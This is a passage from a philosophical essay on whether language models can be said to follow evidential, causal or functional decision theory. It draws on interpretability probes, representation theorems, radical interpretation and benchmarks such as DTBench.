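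A language model might similarly have one internal state that responds to large prizes and another that responds to what the user would approve of, without any state that assigns a value to the complete outcome "a million dollars from an accurate predictor while the user watches". A researcher who looked for a utility for every complete outcome would then find none, even though real internal states produced the choices. Thoma's argument is therefore a good reason not to expect a network to contain every number in a decision theorist's model, but a weaker reason not to look inside the network. Researchers can still check whether the simpler considerations include what an option would be evidence for.

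### Two networks that take one box

Two imaginary networks face Newcomb's problem. Network A stores the predictor's accuracy, computes the expected value of each option and picks the option with the higher value. Network B takes one box whenever the text mentions a predictor. If the accuracy is 99%, both take one box.

Now suppose a researcher changes the accuracy in the text to 50%. Network A computes:

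- One box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- Two boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

It takes both boxes, as it does whenever the accuracy is below 50.05%. Network B still takes one.

An interpretationist would describe the two networks differently because they choose differently. But if we consider only predictors that are at least 60% accurate, EDT predicts both networks' choices perfectly. An interpretationist could then say that both follow EDT over that range, although "it always takes one box" is a shorter description of their choices. For a realist, only network A follows EDT, even though both networks make the same choices throughout that range.

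A harder case is network C, which uses a shortcut. Let M be the prize that may be in the opaque box, k the sure amount in the transparent one and p the predictor's accuracy. One box has an expected value of pM. Two boxes have an expected value of (1 − p)(M + k) + pk, which simplifies to M + k − pM. One box is therefore better when

p > ½ + k/(2M).

Network C computes the right-hand side and compares it with the accuracy. It never works out the value of either option, yet it makes the same choice as network A on every problem of this form. If the sure amount rises to $500,000, the threshold rises to 75%, and both networks take both boxes when the predictor is 60% accurate. A network that had memorised the 50.05% threshold would take only one.

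Network C has states that represent the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs, and these states cause its choices, so it meets the less demanding conditions. Whether it meets the strictest condition depends on how closely its steps have to follow EDT's formula. It would be odd to deny that it follows EDT in Newcomb's problem merely because it rearranged the terms. But its shortcut works only for problems of this form, while network A's method could handle other problems if it had the right probabilities.

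The researcher could also test the networks by changing what they store. If she overwrites the accuracy stored in network A with 0.4 but leaves it at 99% in the text, network A should take both boxes. Network B gets the same text, so it may also store the accuracy, and she might be able to find it there. But overwriting it would not change network B's choice. Finding information inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

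To find out which rule a network follows, she could look at the probability it assigns to the opaque box being full as it evaluates each option. In network A, this probability is 0.99 when it considers taking one box and 0.01 when it considers taking both. A causal network would use the same probability for both options. An FDT network's probabilities would differ as network A's do, so she would also need a problem such as the smoking lesion to distinguish an FDT network from an evidential one. In that problem, an evidential network would assign cancer a probability of 0.2 when considering abstaining and 0.8 when considering smoking, while an FDT network would assign it the same probability in both cases.

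### What counts as a belief in a language model

To look for such states in a real network, researchers first need a way to recognise a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that the usual ways of measuring a person's credences work badly here. One can offer a person a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which she takes, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. In return, researchers can read and edit everything inside the model, and can restart it with no memory of earlier questions. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions:

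- **Accuracy.** The states should be mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** They should fit together. A model that gives high probability to "Paris is in France" should give low probability to "Paris is not in France", and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the states should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
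- **Use.** The model should use the states to help determine its output.

Each condition is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, a small separate model that uses only the network's activations to predict something, such as whether the sentence is true. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had built to detect what a model believed. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts stated without negations, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently picked up some property that accompanied truth in the original sentences. Negations are easy to add to a test, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. For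 example, most educated people accept nearly every true sentence that is suitable for such a test.

The evidence has improved since then. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that true and false statements separate clearly in the activations of large enough models. They also found that editing the activations can make a model treat a true statement as false. Others have found two patterns that separate true statements from false ones, only one of which carries over to new kinds of sentence. Friedman and Duede conclude that there is no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

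Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that models represent the world, whether or not the representations amount to beliefs. Their survey's clearest example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello-GPT also passed the test that network B would fail. When the researchers edited its record of the board, its next moves changed to suit the edited position.

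There is also evidence that networks have states resembling credences. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which researchers trained networks on sequences produced by a hidden process. The networks' activations came to encode the probability of each state the process could be in, given the sequence so far. For language models, *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) cites work showing that internal representations of confidence can influence whether a model declines to answer. It also proposes measuring uncertainty by how large a change to the activations is needed to change the answer. On that approach, a credence might consist in how easily the network's answer would change, rather than in a stored number.

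Newcomb's problem raises a further difficulty because the text stipulates the predictor's accuracy. Friedman and Duede distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as given for some practical purpose. A model might accept, for the puzzle, that the predictor is 99% accurate without believing it. Either attitude could guide its answer, so a probe may not distinguish them. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the evidence and the practical stakes, because belief should respond mainly to evidence, while acceptance also depends on the stakes.

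### Values and plans

Far fewer researchers have looked for desires, according to Friedman and Duede. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) comes close to what a realist about utilities would want. The model had to choose between options that carried different numbers of points and stipulated amounts of pain or pleasure. The study located activations that encode whether an option brings pain or pleasure and how intense it is, and tested where changing them shifts the model's choice. One possible explanation is that the model combines the points and the pain or pleasure into a single representation just before it answers. That would be a kind of weighing, but it leaves open how a model would weigh uncertain outcomes and what probabilities it would use.

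The evidence on planning is more detailed. Goldstein and Levinstein report a 2025 study that traced the steps between input and output in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote rhyming verse, candidate rhymes were active before it had written the line leading up to them. This shows that a word planned for later can influence what a model writes now, but it doesn't show how the model would choose between two plans with uncertain results.

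Agents built on language models can now pursue a software task through many steps and change their approach when something fails, which looks like wanting to finish the task. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider it an open question whether these agents have stable goals. The user supplies the objective, and the agent's training, its instructions and the conversation so far may all favour different behaviour.

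### Has anyone found a decision rule?

No published study appears to have shown that a language model internally weighs outcomes by P(o | a), as EDT does, or by P(o | do(a)), as CDT does. Researchers have found internal states that carry information about truth, confidence and reward, and have shown that some of these states affect the output.

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, come nearest to the distinction. Suppose two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade maths before some of them changed their teaching. This supports a comparison of their later sixth-grade results, but not of their ninth-grade results. Kong and Li wrote 49 pairs of prompts that repeated the same evidence word for word and changed only the causal question. They trained probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The probes classified both prompts correctly in 18 to 21 of the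 pairs, more than probes trained on shuffled labels did. So the models' activations carry some information about which causal question the evidence bears on. Kong and Li note that this doesn't show that the models use that information when they answer. The prompts also didn't ask a model to treat its own choice as evidence, which is where EDT and CDT differ.

Researchers can also steer a network by adding a fixed pattern to its activations to make a behaviour more likely. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, with 36 sets of two-choice questions, one of them about one-boxing. Steering worked on average but was unreliable for many behaviours. Even a pattern that always produced one-boxing would not identify the rule, since it would presumably have much the same effect on networks A and B.

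A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for this kind of evidence. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, such as an outside program. Simple probes could often predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Some decisions reversed when the activations were pushed along the pattern the probes had found, but none did when the pattern was unrelated. If the same happens in Newcomb's problem, a model could settle on one box before writing out the expected-utility calculation.

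Researchers can in principle find a network's whole procedure. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers established that it maps the numbers onto a circle and adds them there. They also found that it first memorised the training examples, then dropped the memorised answers once it had learned the general method. A similar result for EDT would satisfy even a strict realist. But addition has one right answer for each input and involves no beliefs or values, and the network did nothing else.

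### Would humans pass?

If people fail the conditions too, the conditions may be too strict. Burnston, in *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, argues that the science of human decision-making doesn't support the usual philosophical picture, in which beliefs and desires produce an intention, which then directs the body. Neuroscientists who have looked for goals, plans and values have found them spread widely across the brain and mixed up with perception and movement. Burnston favours a view in which possible actions compete. Seeing a jug of water makes drinking one of the competing actions, and a stronger one if the person is thirsty. Abstract thoughts can influence which action wins but don't determine it.

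A realist can accept this about decision rules more easily than about beliefs. Discovering that most people follow neither EDT nor CDT would be much less strange than discovering that nobody believes anything, since most people have never faced a choice in which the two theories clearly disagree. She can therefore require little of a system before ascribing beliefs to it, and much more before ascribing a decision theory.

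Philosophers sometimes call a test "chauvinistic" if a system could fail it simply for being built differently from a human. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise this worry about theories that define belief by the details of human psychology. It doesn't apply to the requirement that an evidential network use P(o | a), because that requirement comes from the definition of EDT rather than from facts about humans. But if neither people nor networks combine credences and utilities in anything like this way, the strict view will make "evidential" true of almost nothing, and we will still need words for the differences in how they choose.

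### Does the rule have to match a circuit?

A network may follow EDT without any identifiable part of it doing the calculation. Like Dennett in his stockbroker example, Dietrich and List accept that the physical facts determine behaviour but deny that this makes a physical explanation the best one. For example, a cat comes into the kitchen because it believes there is food there and wants to eat. Similarly, someone whose computer crashes should look for a software error before tracing the electrons.

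The adding network supports them. Other researchers have found networks that do modular addition by a different method, and it would be unreasonable to say that only one of the methods is addition. Likewise, two networks with very different weights could both follow EDT, and one of them might spread its credence about the predictor over thousands of activations.

This answers only realists who insist on a neat circuit. Others can ask whether changing whatever makes up the credence would change the choice as EDT implies. A researcher could in principle shift thousands of activations together and see whether the network switches its choice at the predicted threshold. Network A would pass this test no matter where it stored the accuracy. Network B would fail however its states were grouped, because its choice doesn't depend on the accuracy.

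To run such a test, the researcher first needs to know what pattern of choices she is trying to explain. Friedman and Duede, borrowing an example from neuroscience, point out that nobody would discover that birds fly by studying an ostrich feather on its own. They recommend observing a model's behavior in many settings before looking for the mechanism. With networks A and B, the question about the 50% predictor first gave the researcher a reason to look for a stored accuracy.

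## If two decision theories fit the same choices, is there a fact about which one the network has?

Two decision theories may fit a network's choices equally well. A realist can say that the network has only one, because only one describes what happens inside it. An interpretationist needs some other reason to prefer one theory, or has to accept that there is no fact about which one the network has. Philosophers have long argued about the same problem for credences and utilities, where the mathematics makes it easier to state.

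### What a representation theorem shows

Suppose someone would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If she maximises expected utility, her credence in rain must be above one half. Enough such comparisons can fix her credences and utilities quite precisely, and a representation theorem gives the conditions under which they do. Meacham and Weisberg describe the typical form of such a theorem in *Rejecting Representationalism*. If an agent's preferences meet certain constraints, then exactly one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of scale) yield an expected-utility ranking that matches her preferences.

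A representation theorem proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that she actually does so. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can also represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until he suddenly acquires Moriarty's credences and utilities, while keeping his own preferences. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still assigns Holmes his old credences and utilities, though he no longer has them.

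The word "one" in the theorem also depends on the assumption that the agent ranks options by expected utility. If we allow other rules, many other sets of credences fit the same preferences. The best-known example comes from Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. He replaces each credence p by c = 9p + 1, so that credences run from 1 to 10, and changes the rule to compensate. The new rule multiplies each credence by the utility, as before, and then subtracts the utility once:

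Σ (c · u − u) = Σ 9p · u = 9 × expected utility

Multiplying every option's value by 9 leaves the options in the same order. The mushroom forager has credence 0.8 that the mushroom is tasty and 0.2 that it is deadly. Her new credences are 8.2 and 2.8. Subtracting 1 from each gives weights of 7.2 and 1.8, so eating has a value of 7.2 × 1 + 1.8 × (−100) = −172.8, and going hungry has a value of −9. These are nine times the old values of −19.2 and −1, so she still doesn't eat the mushroom, and any other choice we gave her would also come out the same as before.

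Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities isn't necessarily the same as having them. One response is to stop treating credences as real. Another is to treat only their order as real, so that the forager finds "tasty" more likely than "deadly" but there is no fact about how much more. A third is to find a further reason, such as simplicity, to think the probabilistic description is the true one.

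Meacham and Weisberg think we would lose too much if only the order of credences were real. Most people would decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. Part of the explanation is presumably that the credences in the first pair are far apart and those in the second are close together, which we can't say if credences have only an order.

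### Why not define credences by the theorem?

Someone might answer that "credence" and "utility" just mean the numbers the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg ask whether this is meant as a discovery about the beliefs and desires we already talk about or as a new definition.

If the claim that people maximise expected utility is meant as a discovery, it conflicts with how they behave. Many of us will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though the saving is the same. Psychologists have documented many such patterns, and some violate the constraints the theorem needs. One could claim instead that people approximately maximise expected utility, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories approximate their choices better. One could also restrict the claim to agents whose preferences do meet the constraints,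 but then there is no evidence for it, because nobody has studied such agents.

If it is a new definition, nobody can refute it, but it is no longer about beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. Under that definition, people who violate the constraints would have no credences or utilities at all.

We can always make the theory fit the shopper's choices by adjusting her utilities. Perhaps she enjoys a bargain on groceries but not on computers. Meacham and Weisberg object that utility then becomes whatever is left of a preference after we take out belief, so saying that she maximises it is trivial. Likewise, if we can choose a network's utilities freely, we can describe almost any network as evidential or as causal.

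### A causal network that takes one box

Suppose a causal network places some value b on being the kind of agent that takes one box, in addition to the money. If q is its credence that the opaque box is full, its options have these values:

- One box: q × 1,000,000 + b
- Two boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

It takes one box whenever b is more than 1,000. Similarly, a causal network that cares about its twin's winnings as much as its own will cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) lists several possible explanations for a language model's cooperation, including concern for the other player, hope of something in return, and a mistaken belief about what the other player will do.

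Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a general recipe for such explanations. They define a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for anything else. An agent that always picks the act with the highest immediate reward then behaves exactly as observed. EDT and CDT always recommend the same act under this reward, because choosing an act both causes it and is perfect evidence that one performs it.

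A fixed bonus is fairly easy to detect. If b is 5,000, the network takes both boxes once the transparent one holds more than $5,000, no matter how good the predictor is. With a 99% accurate predictor, an evidential network would keep taking one box until the transparent one held $980,000. With a predictor no better than chance, the evidential network would take both boxes for an extra $1,000, while the network with the bonus would still take one.

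To match EDT every time, the bonus must change with the predictor's accuracy. As before, M is the possible prize, k the sure amount and p the network's credence that the predictor is right. EDT recommends taking one box when (2p − 1)M is more than k, so a causal network with a bonus of (2p − 1)M makes the same choices. For a prize of $1,000,000, the bonus is 980,000 at 99% accuracy, 200,000 at 60% and zero at 50%. No choice in a problem of this form can then distinguish the two descriptions.

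### An evidential network that smokes

The tickle defence does the reverse for the smoking lesion problem. Suppose the agent in the earlier example notices that she wants to smoke, and noticing this raises her credence in cancer to 0.8. Smoking gives her no further evidence. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, EDT assigns −7 to smoking and −8 to abstaining, so she smokes, as she would under CDT.

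This defence only works if the agent knows the relevant facts about itself. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, an online discussion of the problem, accepts the defence but adds that smoking is again evidence of the lesion if the agent can't introspect perfectly. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes an agent for which the defence would fail. One part of the agent models the world without any information about the agent's utility function, and another part combines this model with the utility function to evaluate each option. The agent therefore acts on its desires but can't use them as evidence when it estimates its risk of cancer.

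*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains how the philosopher Ellery Eells extended the defence to Newcomb's problem. Eells assumed that whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational agent's choice must work through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what those are, she learns nothing new about the boxes from her choice, so EDT recommends taking both.

Brian Skyrms found a difficulty with this. Suppose the agent learns about herself gradually as she deliberates. While she is undecided, one-boxing is still strong evidence of a full box, so she leans towards it. The surer she becomes that she will take one box, the weaker this evidence becomes. At some point her credence that the box is full is only 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. This difference is worth $1,000, which exactly cancels the money in the transparent box, so she gets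 stuck there, inclined to take one box but not certain that she will. Huttegger shows that other plausible models of deliberation avoid this result, but accepts that EDT and CDT can still conflict when an agent expects to carry out her decisions imperfectly.

An evidential network that had information about its own inclination to smoke would assign cancer a probability of 0.8 both when evaluating smoking and when evaluating abstaining, as would a causal network with the same information. Someone looking for a decision rule inside the evidential network would mistake it for a causal one if they looked only at these two probabilities.

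The two networks still differ under the definitions that MacDermott and colleagues use, which classify decision theories by the calculation rather than the choices. A researcher could in principle test for this difference by deleting the network's information about its own inclination. An evidential network's two probabilities would then differ and it would abstain, while a causal network's would stay equal and it would smoke. A realist can therefore say how the networks differ, even if they never make different choices in ordinary use.

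### When do two descriptions say the same thing?

Some differences between descriptions don't matter, even to a realist. A desk has the same length whether it is measured in metres or inches. Elliott asks which alternatives to ordinary expected utility differ from it only in this way, and compares six representations that all yield the same preferences. The table applies them to the forager and shows whether, on each view, they describe the same psychology as the ordinary one.

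| Representation | Credences (tasty, deadly) | Numerical realist | Scalar realist | Structural realist | Constructivist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | 0.8, 0.2 | same | same | same | same |
| Credences times 10 | 8, 2 | different | same | same | same |
| Zynda's 9p + 1 | 8.2, 2.8 | different | different | same | same |
| 10 to the power p | 6.3, 1.6 | different | different | same | same |
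| Credences plus an attitude to risk | 0.64, 0.04 | different | different | different | same |
| Utilities that depend on the state of the world | 0.5, 0.5 | different | different | different | same |

Constructivists treat preferences as fundamental, so they think nothing could make one representation more correct than another that fits the same preferences. Numerical realists think at most one set of numbers is correct. Elliott suspects many newcomers to decision theory assume this without noticing. Scalar realists think sets of numbers that differ only in their unit can be equally correct, like lengths in metres and inches.

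Structural realists, including Elliott, also allow a change of format. Laying a 2-metre plank end to end with a 3-metre plank gives 5 metres. If we wrote each length as 10 to the power of its length in metres, we would multiply 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000 instead of adding 2 and 3. The planks would be the same, though we would have to rewrite any physical law that mentions length. Zynda's example is similar, in that the numbers and the formula both look different, but each credence has a counterpart that plays the same role.

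Elliott adds conditions to keep this from making every representation equivalent. Each credence and each utility must translate into its counterpart one value at a time. Credences and utilities must also be independent, meaning that any admissible credences can be combined with any admissible utilities. For example, the forager could learn more about mushrooms without changing what she wants, or stop fearing death without changing what she believes about mushrooms.

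The last row of the table fails these conditions. If we set the forager's credences to 0.5 each, we can recover her preferences only by multiplying her utilities by 1.6 where the mushroom is tasty and by 0.4 where it is deadly. Going hungry, which had a utility of −1, now has −1.6 in the first case and −0.4 in the second, so no rule can translate the old utilities one at a time. The representation with an attitude to risk normally fails too, because it adds a third psychological factor that cancels out the change in credences. Elliott allows another reading, on which the credence and the risk attitude together make up a credence in the ordinary theory's sense.

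Elliott doesn't discuss EDT and CDT, but the independence requirement helps decide between them for the network that takes one box. The causal description gives this network a bonus of (2p − 1)M for being a one-boxer, where p is its credence about the predictor. On that description, the network could not lose confidence in the predictor without also caring less about being a one-boxer. A structural realist can therefore reject the causal description as a mere rewriting of the evidential one.

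A defender of the causal description could reply that the network values taking one box from a predictor *with a certain track record*. The record is then part of the outcome, so the utilities are independent again. But a researcher can add to the prompt that someone forged the record. An evidential network that believed this would take both boxes, whereas a network that valued the record as stated would still take one.

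Independence does not help with the smoking lesion, because the causal network and the evidential network with full information about its own inclination both have ordinary credences and utilities.

### A test that changes only the stakes

If a model's credences are independent of its utilities, higher stakes should not change how likely it thinks something is. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this on six small models with roughly 2 to 12 billion weights. They wrote 200 short cases based on public datasets, such as a student who has failed every course. They asked each model how likely the student was to drop out, without mentioning any decision. In a fresh conversation, they gave it the same evidence, asked it to decide whether to intervene, and told it how bad each kind of mistake would be.

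The right choice follows from the probability and the two costs. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, a model should intervene when its credence in dropout is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 0.09. The experiment used five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision.

When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, their stated probabilities shifted by about 0.16 to 0.24 once the costs appeared, after allowing for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of the choices contradicted the probability given in the same answer. Three of the models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of choices when they reasoned step by step, but this reasoning didn't reliably keep the probabilities stable. Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to repeat their original probability and choose accordingly, which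 cut the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12 with short answers. The trained models also contradicted themselves less, though they still did so in 16% to 43% of cases when the costs took a form missing from their training.

The untrained models' answers are hard to reconcile with a stable credence that informs every decision. They are weaker evidence about larger models, which earlier studies found to be fairly coherent. Training improved the results, but a model rewarded for repeating a number may have learned a habit of reporting rather than a stable credence. The experiment also treats the probability of dropout as the same whichever option the model picks, so EDT and CDT never disagree. It therefore tests whether a model has the independent credences and utilities that both theories need, but not which theory it follows.

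### A trilemma for radical interpretation

Davidson and Lewis hoped that representation theorems would show how to work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that no existing theorem can do this. Their interpreter knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla and has to deduce what she believes and wants. They think he must start with her preferences, because the principle of charity is of little use until he knows what evidence she has and how she interprets it. Whichever theorem he then uses, it leaves her beliefs undetermined, requires too much of her preferences, or relies on facts he has no access to.

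Jeffrey's theory, which Davidson and Lewis both relied on, requires little of Karla, but it fixes only the product of each proposition's probability and utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider two propositions. The first is that Karla will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and the second is the same except that it will snow in Copenhagen. Suppose the first has probability 0.2 and utility 2, and the second has probability 0.25 and utility 1. As long as nothing she considers has a utility of −2 or less, another pair of probability and utility functions represents all her preferences equally well. It gives the first proposition probability 0.4 and utility 1, and the second probability 0.375 and utility of about 0.67. The products are still 0.4 and 0.25, but the first proposition is now more probable than the second. So even an interpreter who knew all her choices couldn't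 tell from them which proposition she really thinks is more likely.

Leonard Savage's theory does yield a single probability function, but only for an agent with preferences about very strange acts. For each possible consequence, there must be an act that brings it about whatever happens. Karla would need preferences about acts that have the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity survives another 200,000 years. Nobody has such preferences, and it would be odd if having beliefs required them.

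James Joyce adds facts to Jeffrey's theory about which of two propositions the agent is more confident in, but the interpreter was trying to find those out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer "if we have chicken, there will be white wine" to "if we have beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but can't tell from her choice which conditional she would rather have true.

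Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that CDT does no better. Its usual versions add beliefs about causes to a theory like Jeffrey's, so they have the same problem, and causal beliefs are especially hard to infer from behaviour.

For practical purposes, we can often avoid this problem with a language model by asking it which outcome is more likely. But this relies on already knowing what its words mean, which is one of the things Davidson and Lewis wanted to explain. The experiment with the small models also showed that the probability in a model's answer is not always the one that fits its choice. The trilemma is therefore a more serious problem for interpretationism as a theory of what makes ascriptions true than as a method for studying networks.

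### Indeterminacy, simplicity and naturalness

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume there is a fact about which combination Karla thinks is more likely. An interpretationist can deny this and accept that some of her beliefs are indeterminate. Lewis accepted indeterminacy only where the person really is confused, like a compulsive thief with conflicting desires. If two interpretations disagreed more than that, he thought we must have overlooked some constraint. Davidson was prepared to accept more indeterminacy. Accepting it for a network would mean that if EDT with self-knowledge and CDT both fit everything the network would ever do, there is no further fact about which one it follows. That seems tolerable when the two theories agree about every choice, but it is harder to accept if deleting one piece of information inside the network would make it behave as only one of them predicts.

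Other interpretationists look for a further constraint to decide between such interpretations. Zynda mentions simplicity, which does help with Newcomb's problem, because "it follows EDT and wants money" is shorter than "it follows CDT, wants money, and values taking one box by (2p − 1)M". Lewis later replied to a similar problem about the meanings of words by proposing that some properties are more natural than others and that we should prefer interpretations that use the more natural ones. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson answer that naturalness doesn't help with Karla, since neither of her two probability functions is more natural than the other.

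Simplicity can also favour the wrong description. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows everything a person would do and wants to separate her goals from how she pursues them. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The simplest descriptions include one on which she has no goals and just behaves as she does, and one on which her only goal in each situation is to do what she does. A description on which she wants the opposite of what we would normally say, and is correspondingly bad at getting it, is about as simple as the normal one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people want or how they reason that no amount of observation could supply.

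Charity is one source of such assumptions, since an interpreter who expects a network to want intelligible things will not ascribe a desire to do whatever it does. Williams proposes a stronger version, in which the interpreter represents the subject as being as responsive to reasons as possible, though Hattiangadi has argued that this too allows several interpretations. An interpretationist could also require that the credences and utilities she ascribes correspond to states that a researcher can change separately. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts, so he could apply this test to a network. If no separate state in the network corresponded to the changing bonus, he would reject the causal description that includes it, as would a structural realist.

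## Do language models answer different decision problems as one theory would?

A single choice often fits more than one decision theory. One-boxing, for example, fits both evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Fewer theories fit a whole set of choices, so researchers have given language models many problems and compared the models' answers with what each theory recommends.

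### DTBench

The main test of this kind is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built it, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's decision gives information about how similar agents behave.

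Of these questions, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. They ask, for example, what causal decision theory (CDT) would recommend in a given case. A convinced two-boxer can get full marks. Random guessing scores 40%. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) say they expect a perfect model to score very close to 100%, because a second expert, Emery Cooper, independently checked all the questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 98%, or about eight mistakes.

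The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend one-boxing, and have no right or wrong answers. The usual measure is the share of answers that match EDT's recommendation, so a model that matches EDT on 104 questions scores 80%.

This score combines two meanings of "the network is evidential." Most attitude questions are about what to do in some situation, but a few are about whether the model agrees more with EDT or with CDT. A model could match EDT on the first kind and reject it on the second. Nobody pays out any money, so even the first kind only shows which option the model picks in a hypothetical choice.

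The capability questions also help us interpret a model's choices. If a model can't work out what CDT recommends, its choice of EDT's option is little evidence of what it thinks of CDT. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis that algorithmically varied the stories and payoffs of Newcomb-type problems, found 93.8% performance on EDT questions but only 48.7% on CDT ones. A model that makes eight mistakes in 407 questions understands both theories well enough to choose between them.

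### More capable models side with EDT more often

When Oesterheld and colleagues published the first results in 2024, models that did better on the capability questions also gave EDT's answers more often. This could have happened even if all models leaned towards EDT equally, because the weaker ones might have misread more of the problems and so picked more of their answers at random. To check, the researchers grouped the capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. They found that a model's overall capability still predicted its attitude after they allowed for how well it understood that particular scenario.

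The models from 2024 are long out of date, but the pattern has held. These are the correlations in 2026 between how often a model rejects CDT's answer and three other things:

| Models | DTBench capability | TextArena score | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 (flagship models only) |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, is about 94% for Anthropic's models and 30% for OpenAI's. Across all companies, the correlation with DTBench capability is 0.8. It falls only to 0.78 without Anthropic's models, so the pattern isn't limited to them.

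The cause is unknown. Anthropic's newer models are also its more capable ones, so anything else that changed from one release to the next would produce much the same trend. Later models may have trained on more text from, or influenced by, the online forum LessWrong, where most people who write about Newcomb's problem favour taking one box. Other companies' models may have picked up the leaning by training on Claude's outputs. Another possible cause is training in which several models work together. Models that reason better may also find EDT's arguments more convincing.

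Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results at different effort settings, which control how much computation a model spends on an answer. Both capability and agreement with EDT rose with effort. The weights are the same at every setting, so differences in training between models can't explain this part of the pattern, and something about longer reasoning changes the answers. The benchmark's makers looked for the same effect in the most recent models from several companies, but the results were too noisy to interpret, partly because extra effort no longer improves the capability scores much.

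### The benchmark rarely separates EDT from FDT

Anthropic had reported the same correlation earlier in 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that card, suggests that the attitude score measures some other pattern of decisions, which questions written to separate EDT from CDT capture only roughly. Claude Mythos Preview had an almost perfect capability score at the time but was far from always choosing EDT's answer. Opus 4.7 also answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT.

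FDT is the obvious candidate for the other pattern. It gives the same answer as EDT on nearly all DTBench questions, so a high score is consistent with either theory. The benchmark has very few problems like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT dispute that EDT recommends not smoking.

XOR blackmail is one of the exceptions. A company may have a scandal coming that would cost it $150 million. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly sends a letter demanding $100 million only if either there is a scandal or the company will pay, but not both. If the letter arrives and the company pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

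FDT also recommends refusing, but it does so by comparing the two policies before any letter arrives. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, a company that would refuse loses $150 million in that 1% of cases and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.5 million. A company that would pay has the same average loss from scandals and also pays $100 million in the other 99% of cases, for an average total of $100.5 million.

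Mythos 5 refused, and its written reasoning included FDT's point that refusers rarely get letters. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT recommend the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT recommends the same answer as CDT and a different one from EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. Anthropic suggests that a trend towards FDT may describe the model better than a trend towards EDT.

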